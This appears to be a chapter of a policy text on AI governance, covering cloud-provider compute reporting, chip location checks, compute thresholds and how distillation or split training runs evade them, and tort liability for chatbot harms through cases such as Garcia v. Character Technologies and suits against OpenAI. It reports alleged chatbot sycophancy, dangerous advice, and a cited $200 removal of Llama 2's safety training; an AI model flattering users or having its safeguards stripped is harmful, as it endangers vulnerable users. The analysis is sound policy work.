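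The provider could measure a customer's computing without looking at the customer's code or data, because it bills by the chip-hour. On H100s running at 30% of full speed, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations take about 110 million chip-hours. The provider can also cut off a customer at any time, which Egan and Heim consider a major advantage over chip export controls, since a government cannot recall a chip after it has left the country.

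Verifying what the customer is doing is harder. Running a popular model for millions of users can take as much computing power as training a new one, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Network traffic offers clues, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas in training most of the traffic is between the chips.

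Customers might evade the checks by dividing their work among providers. Bank customers have done something similar. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers avoided this by splitting large sums into smaller ones, which Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could likewise rent a third of the computing power for a training run from each of three providers. Each would record 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and none would know that the total exceeded 10²⁶. The providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but competition law may restrict what they can share.

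Enforcement also matters. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with all the rules on financial crime in 2022. Checks on cloud customers should cost far less, because only a few customers of a few providers would reach the threshold.

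### The cloud rules so far

In January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when certain foreign customers train large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Unlike Egan and Heim's plan, the rule would require identity checks on foreign customers however little computing they used, and it would not cover American developers.

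Many small providers do not have enough chips to train a frontier model, but the rule would still have required them to check foreign customers. The i2Coalition, a trade group that filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) in response, consists mostly of small and medium-sized businesses.

The rule never took effect in that form, as far as public records show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. The rule rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked by then, and partly on the earlier Executive Order 13984, which called for the identity checks.

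American policy has since focused on China. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

On 16 November, the department itself went further, issuing a rule to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, a type that agencies can usually put into effect before considering public comments.

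A provider cannot reliably obey such a ban without knowing who its customers are, including who is behind a shell company. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to make many of the checks in the 2024 proposal. But it gives the government no information about what American developers are training.

### Executive Order 14110 and reports of training runs

For about fifteen months, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, because a specialised model trained with much less computing might still help design a biological weapon. Developers also had to report how they protected their models' weights.

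The general threshold applied to models that did not yet exist. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, knew of no model that had officially passed it by July 2024.

Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that when Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, its main safety and transparency requirements ended immediately. According to IAPP, proposed rules also stopped, though agencies' completed recommendations would probably remain. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* explains that three days later, Trump told advisers to identify any other actions under the order that conflicted with his policy.

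The government lost these reports shortly before they would have become more useful. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which came out less than six months later, took five times the threshold. California and New York laws also use the figure of 10²⁶, but neither state's law requires developers to announce a training run in advance.

Reports from developers and cloud providers would be more useful if officials could compare them. If a developer reported a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and its provider had billed it for enough chip-hours to do ten times as much, an official could ask about the difference. The difference might be innocent, because final training runs can be a small part of a developer's research computing. The comparison would therefore expose hidden runs only if developers also had to account for the rest of their computing.

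### Checking where chips are

A sales record shows who bought a chip, but the buyer may have smuggled it abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as options for doing this.

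The signals can show roughly where a chip is because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets the reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key that is hard to extract, or a smuggler could leave another device in Singapore to reply in its place.

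In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

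The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the method, so it might not require signals at all. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, read the version that a House committee passed in March and points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that its inspections are only "periodic". A company that knew when inspectors were coming could borrow chips to replace any that were missing. Rehman also objects that the department would have a year to introduce the first requirement. In mid-November, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes.

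A chip that can report its location could also enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed their digital licences. This would turn the register into a licensing scheme, but a hacker who gained control of the system might shut down data centres around the world. Sastry and colleagues think such controls may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

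### A fixed threshold in a changing field

Most of these duties depend on a compute threshold, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, the computing needed to match the model in the earlier example would fall below one threshold after another.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Above 10²⁶ (United States)? | Above 10²⁵ (European Union)? |
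|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

If the original model could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally dangerous one would fall below the American threshold after a year and the European one after three. Leading developers also keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, 81 of them with more than 10²⁶.

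A regulator could move the threshold, but the direction is not obvious. It would have to cut the threshold to a third each year to keep covering every model as capable as the first one. To cover only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year, in line with the growth Epoch AI has measured. After one year the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 15.

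The better choice depends on the danger. A biological weapon doesn't become less deadly because better models exist, so a model's absolute ability matters. With cyberattacks, defenders can use the newest models to fix flaws, so an attacker with last year's model may be less of a threat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that experts revise thresholds regularly and notes that the European Commission can already change its threshold without a new act of parliament.

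### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler admit that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but none of these links is exact. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

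Heim and Koessler consider compute the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It is cheap to measure, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also spares small firms, because that much compute cost about $70 million in 2024 under Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions.

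Under one proposal, crossing the computing threshold would trigger notification, testing and perhaps some temporary precautions. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer needed. The European Union similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, although the number of users does not by itself prove that a platform is harmful.

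In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that compute thresholds as governments have used them are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objects that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over other numbers. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data and training methods can also make up for a model's smaller size. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

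The comparison shows that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one with 80 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion. Comparing models from different years also mixes the effect of scale with that of better methods. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, even though some small models beat larger ones.

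Hooker recommends a threshold that moves automatically, for example to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines compute with other measures. This would keep the threshold from soon going out of date. But developers would need to know before training whether they would be covered, so the regulator would probably have to base the threshold on the previous year's models. A percentage also covers the same share of models whether the year's releases are harmless or dangerous.

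Her objections matter more when crossing the threshold has severe consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for registration because registering a harmless model does little damage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use them to trigger a pause in AI development. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against letting compute determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. If a filing takes a week of staff time, registering fifty harmless models wastes about a year of work. Pausing the same fifty models could delay useful products for years, and a dangerous model just below the threshold could still go ahead.

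### Ability that training compute misses

Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the compute used in initial training, because later training usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They wrote before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. When xAI released Grok 4, it said that it had run reinforcement learning on the scale of the initial training. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for each stage, Heim and Koessler's method would count only the first 6 × 10²⁵. California's law counts both stages, so the model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the law's threshold of 10²⁶.

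Training compute also leaves out the computing that models such as OpenAI's o1 use to answer each question. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates. With 10¹¹ active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first generates a million tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁷, a thousand times as many. Fifty million such answers would take about 10²⁵ operations.

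*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more computing power to run a model could make one below the threshold as powerful as one above it. A model of GPT-4's ability might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computing power, but the paper includes results that kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. If the threshold counted this computing power, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer cannot know in advance. Cloud providers could at least notice the largest users.

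Distillation saves even more computing. Suppose a model with 10¹² active parameters generates 10¹² tokens of answers, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and a developer uses the answers to train a model a tenth the size. The training takes another 6 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula. The total of 2.6 × 10²⁴ is about a quarter of the European threshold, even if the regulator counts the operations used to produce the answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, lists distillation among the main ways around compute thresholds. Fine-tuning can take even less computing. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200 on one chip.

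Training across several sites mainly weakens the registers of data centres and the checks by cloud providers. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would not have had to report either one under Executive Order 14110, although together they exceeded its threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised the same problem for identity checks, which proposals usually apply only to customers who rent enough computing for a large model. Developers required to report training runs would still have to do so, however many sites they used.

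Together, these developments make training compute a worse measure of danger than it was in 2024, but it is still useful for finding the companies that train the largest models, which is all a first filter needs to do.

### Privacy and legitimate users

The checks would collect sensitive information about people who had done nothing wrong. A company's directors would have to give their home addresses to a cloud provider, and a leak could expose them to fraud or threats. Egan and Heim's list of possible risk factors includes ties to a "country of concern", such as a senior manager's affiliation with one of its research institutions. A start-up could therefore be reported to the government because of where one of its scientists works.

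Businesses would also risk exposing their secrets. A competitor who learned that a developer had booked 110 million chip-hours from March could guess the size and release date of the developer's next model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop AI themselves, so their cloud customers might have to explain their plans to a rival. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government database of such information would be an attractive target for spies.

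They recommend excluding consumer hardware and small-scale computing, limiting what officials can demand, and letting companies challenge decisions in court. They also suggest that chips could keep encrypted logs, which might let a regulator confirm that a run followed the rules without seeing the data or the model. Much of this technology still needs research.

A threshold that affects only large companies today may affect smaller ones later. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $70 million training run of 2024 would cost about $7 million by 2031, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. Unless the regulator raised the threshold, they would have to go through checks designed for a few of the world's richest companies.

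Foreign customers can look for other suppliers. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services because it might push China to build its own and leave the United States with less information. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting off chips could lead to a separate supply chain without American involvement. American officials would then have no sales records, cloud customer records or location signals for the chips in that supply chain.

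## Liability for harm under present law

Registers and licences operate before any harm occurs and do not compensate victims. An injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue under tort law, which deals with civil wrongs other than broken contracts. In a negligence claim, the person suing (the plaintiff) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The defendant can then raise defences.

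Suppose Lena asks her pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner, and it wrongly answers that she can. She bleeds internally and spends three weeks in hospital, which costs her $200,000 in bills and lost wages. Lena could sue the pharmacy, the small software company that built the chatbot and sold it to the pharmacy, and the large developer whose model the chatbot is built on.

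A real case went through the first of these steps in 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. The defendants asked for dismissal, but Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead (*Order*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the order does not establish what happened.

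### Duty of care

The pharmacy owes Lena a duty of care when it answers her questions about medicines. It is less clear that the model's developer, which does not know of her, owes her one. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk.

Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway found that the defendants owed a duty even without such a relationship, because by releasing the app to the public they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

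Florida's rule on duty requires only general foresight of the danger, which eases the foreseeability problem that Scherer described. A developer could not avoid the duty merely by showing that no one had predicted what its model did.

Many of Garcia's allegations about foresight drew on information from inside Google. According to her complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that the two founders had worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had also warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. A company that studies the dangers of its products therefore creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, and may be tempted to study them less. But doing so would not protect it, because plaintiffs can also allege inadequate testing, as those suing OpenAI do.

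### Several companies behind one product

Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product dangerously defective.

Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged, among other things, that it had contributed intellectual property to the app's design and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud chips. Conway noted that merely publishing technology that Character Technologies then imitated would not have made Google a component supplier.

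In an earlier case, a Florida court declined to find that a maker of car seats had become a substantial participant merely by designing them with the car company. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses resembles the seat maker. If its engineers had spent three months adapting the model for Lena's pharmacy, its position would be closer to Google's as described in Garcia.

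### Product or service

Lena would rather not have to prove carelessness. American law often makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but it generally judges services by negligence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court accepted that description, the product liability claims against the company could fail.

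Courts have been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. One rejected the claim of a mother who said a video game was a defective product because it had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff blamed a crash on a design that distracted the driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from ideas the characters expressed.

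The line is hard to draw for a language model, whose main function is to produce words. Lena's injury came from a false sentence, but her lawyers would do better to argue that the chatbot did not check its answers against a database of drug interactions, because that is a design fault. Whether product law covers her injury may depend on how they describe its cause.

Strict liability still requires a defect. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on two tests for a defect: whether ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits. The second test resembles how negligence law weighs costs and benefits, so strict liability for a product's design is less strict than its name suggests.

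### Proving what went wrong

After a car accident, an engineer can point to a weak bolt and show that a stronger one would have held. The National Law Review article notes that a model's answer may not correspond to any particular piece of programming. Lena's expert could instead test the chatbot's responses. If it gave dangerous advice in 40 of 1,000 test conversations and a competitor's chatbot did so in two, the jury would have some evidence that a safer design was available. The expert would need the version Lena used, which the company may have replaced.

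Much of the best evidence is in the company's files. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a procedure called discovery. National Law Review predicts that the main fight in the OpenAI cases will be over discovery. The plaintiffs will want safety evaluations, discussions of product plans and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

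Companies may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers, and plaintiffs accuse some of abusing this right. In September 2026, a federal judge ordered Meta to review 300 documents again in litigation over social media addiction, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for "attorney-client privilege".

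### Cause and damage

Lena must also show that the advice probably caused her bleeding, since people on blood thinners sometimes bleed anyway. Let r₀ be their normal risk and r₁ the risk for those who follow the chatbot's advice. The chance that the advice caused a particular bleed is (r₁ − r₀)/r₁. If the advice raises the risk from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, that chance is one third.

Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose the advice raises the risk of a bleed from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If 100,000 people followed it, 300 would bleed, 100 of them because of the advice. The chance that the advice caused any one plaintiff's bleed would be one in three, so on these figures alone every plaintiff would lose and the companies would pay nothing. If the risk rose to 5 in 1,000 instead, the chance would be 60%, and every plaintiff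 could win, including the 200 who would have bled anyway.

Evidence about the individual can change these odds, and chatbot conversations leave unusually good records. A transcript can show what the chatbot told Lena and when. Causation is harder to prove when a person made a decision between the conversation and the harm. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

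The damage must also be of a kind that tort law compensates. Lena's hospital stay qualifies. If the chatbot had only persuaded her to buy a useless $40 cream, she would normally have to rely on contract or consumer law, because courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. Claims for emotional harm can also be difficult. Conway found that Garcia had not described conduct outrageous enough to support a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

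### Defences and judgment

The pharmacy might point out that Lena ignored a leaflet warning against the combination. If the jury found her 20% responsible, most American states would cut her award from $200,000 to $160,000. The leaflet could also defeat any claim that nobody had warned her.

The defendants' broadest argument in Garcia's case was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but said they had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described this as a rejection of the argument, but she left the question open.

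AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. National Law Review considers this defence unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now focus on the chatbots' design.

Suppose Lena wins the full $200,000. The jury assigns 50% of the blame to the software company, 30% to the model's developer and 20% to the pharmacy, but the software company is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from either the developer or the pharmacy. If each defendant pays only its own share, she gets $100,000. American states differ on which rule applies.

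Garcia was among the families who settled with Character Technologies in January 2026. Her case never reached a jury, and no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports settlements in several such cases and notes that the company has barred users under 18 from talking to its chatbots.

### Private suits against OpenAI

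The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more followed on a single day that November. Their claims included wrongful death, product liability, negligence and breaches of consumer law, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

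In early 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together 13 cases so that the parties could deal with shared evidence and legal questions once, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though National Law Review counts 12. By August, the court had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

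A related federal case over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case deals mainly with his mother's death and the federal case with his. The federal judge refused to wait for the state case because it might not resolve everything.

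In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A licensing requirement can therefore matter in a lawsuit even if no authority has tried to enforce it against an AI company.

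### Suits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's CEO, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts allege unfair or deceptive business practices, and the rest are for negligence, product liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* and Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

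Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their suits but filed them separately. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so at least one suit covers development as well as the finished product.

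These are mainly consumer-protection suits. Under Florida's consumer-protection law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek penalties without proving that the statement caused a particular death, but a private plaintiff suing under the same law, such as Garcia, must prove causation and actual damage.

Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum depends on how the court counts violations. If OpenAI showed a misleading advertisement to a million Floridians, the maximum would be $10,000 if the advertisement counted as one violation and $10 billion if each viewing did. The money would mostly go to the state, and victims would often still need to bring their own tort claims.

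A company could also avoid a claim based only on deception by describing its product's dangers honestly and selling it anyway. Florida's counts on unfair practices are broader because they are also based on ChatGPT's design and its lack of age checks.

The states have had some success with this strategy against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for misleading the public about children's safety, and a judge later ordered $567 million in further relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026, Meta also agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. The settlement included stronger safety measures for children (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says it has already built protections for young users. It will probably argue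 that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that people who were harmed were in crisis before they used it.

| Case | Legal theory | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Mainly tort, plus consumer protection | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| Coordinated cases in California | Tort and consumer protection | Lead lawyers approved in August 2026 |
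| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (the Soelberg case) | Tort and unfair competition | Judge refused to pause the case in April 2026 |
| Suit over the Florida State University shooting | Tort | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Consumer protection and tort | Filed in June 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection | Filed in October 2026 |

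### Changes by statute

Legislatures can settle some of these questions without waiting for the courts. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

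A European in Lena's position would have to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Once she had made a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose evidence it held. If the company refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or causal link that she had shown to be likely. The company could try to rebut these presumptions.

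The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers of opaque models are likely to use this defence, although member states may restrict it.

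A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under national negligence rules. In some cases, courts would have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of discriminatory hiring software therefore gets no help from either directive.

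California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm or that someone else shares the blame. Most of Lena's burden of proof therefore remains.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive this liability. Like the licensing bills, it has not become law and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

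### Strengths and weaknesses of courts

Scherer thought courts were the best institution for deciding who is responsible after an AI system causes harm. Courts are good at finding the facts of a single case, since each side has a strong reason to look for evidence and challenge the other's. But they must wait for somebody to sue, they develop the law slowly, and they depend on experts the parties hire. Two well-paid experts might give Lena's jury opposite accounts of the chatbot, and the jurors might have no good way to tell which was right.

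Recent cases support the complaint about speed. Garcia's case ended almost two years after her son's death without a ruling on whether the app was defective. The suits filed in November 2025 concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026, before lead lawyers had been approved in the coordinated cases. Nine state courts will consider similar claims against OpenAI in parallel, and they may disagree.

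Courts can sometimes act before the most serious harm occurs. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that she was in danger from a former boyfriend whose delusions ChatGPT had allegedly fuelled. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Within days of her suit, a judge ordered the company to keep it suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

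The eight states ask the courts for a far broader order, which would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted it would be deciding what a developer may build, much like a licensing authority, but without technical staff or an agreed test for alignment. At a discussion in California, a federal chief judge asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

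### What developers can learn from lawsuits

A lawsuit can show how a product failed in ordinary use, while a review board can tell a developer what its members expect to go wrong and a licensing authority can tell it whether a model passed the required tests. In her complaint, Garcia linked particular features, such as characters that claimed to be real people or licensed therapists, to one boy's decline over ten months. Other developers can look for the same features in their own products. Discovery may also reveal internal warnings that a company would never have shown to a board.

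Damages can encourage precautions that no official has thought of. If each serious error costs the pharmacy's software supplier $200,000, the supplier has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent such errors, whether that is a drug database, a warning or a pharmacist who checks risky answers. Companies learn less about prevention from cases that settle, because a settlement can end a case before anyone establishes what went wrong. Character Technologies' ban on minors and OpenAI's new features for teenagers both came after lawsuits, but bad publicity and the threat of new laws may also have contributed.

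Liability can also make developers too cautious. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot prevents 50 hospital stays a year and causes five. Patients are better off with it, but its makers may have to pay for the five it causes and earn little from the 50 it prevents. They might make it refuse every question about medicines. A regulator could weigh both figures, whereas a court mostly hears from people the product has hurt.

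### Harm without a plaintiff

Developers learn nothing from some harms because nobody sues. If bad tax advice from a chatbot costs ten million people $3 each, the total loss is $30 million, but no one will hire a lawyer to recover $3. A class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, can help if the members' cases are similar enough. Bernard and Hendrix describe a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. But many companies' terms of service forbid class actions and require private arbitration.

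States can sue over some of these scattered losses. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT has weakened users' critical thinking, a harm that an individual would struggle to prove. A state must still persuade a judge that the harm is real, and attorneys general choose which cases to bring.

Other victims cannot find the person or company responsible. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may not know who called or which model produced the voice. If the caller ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer will have no record of the call. In the blood thinner example, the companies are known, but nobody can tell which 100 of the 300 bleeds the advice caused.

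Harm to society may injure no one in a way that tort law recognises. If fake videos make voters distrust genuine ones, everyone is somewhat worse off, but no voter can show a loss of their own. The nearest remedy is public nuisance, a claim over interference with rights that the whole public shares. Florida's suit includes a public nuisance claim, but the claim's prospects are uncertain. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of a legal product.

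Near misses also rarely lead to lawsuits. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and leaves without damaging anything, the hospital may have little to claim, although the incident could be an important warning. A regulator could require the developer to report it. If the agent instead shut down hospitals across the country, thousands of people would have claims, and perhaps no company would have enough money to pay them.

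## Liability for catastrophic harm

A company that causes a catastrophe may owe far more in damages than it can pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its victims are not fully compensated, and it has too little reason to prevent the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company worth $500 million has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and $5 million of precautions would halve this chance. The precautions reduce the expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, so they save society twice what they cost. But the company can lose only the $500 million it is worth, so its expected liability falls only from $5 million to $2.5 million. The precautions cost the company more than they save it, so it does not take them. They would save the company at least as much as they cost only if it were worth at least $1 billion.

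A company worth $1 trillion could pay the $2 billion, so it would take the precautions. If the disaster were larger, it would have the same problem as the smaller company. The table shows the most that society and the company would each gain by halving a 1% chance of harm.

| Company's worth | Possible harm | Gain to society | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2 billion | $10 million | $2.5 million |
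| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion |

People harmed by a large company might collect even less than these figures suggest, because much of its market value depends on the profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster could destroy those expectations within days.

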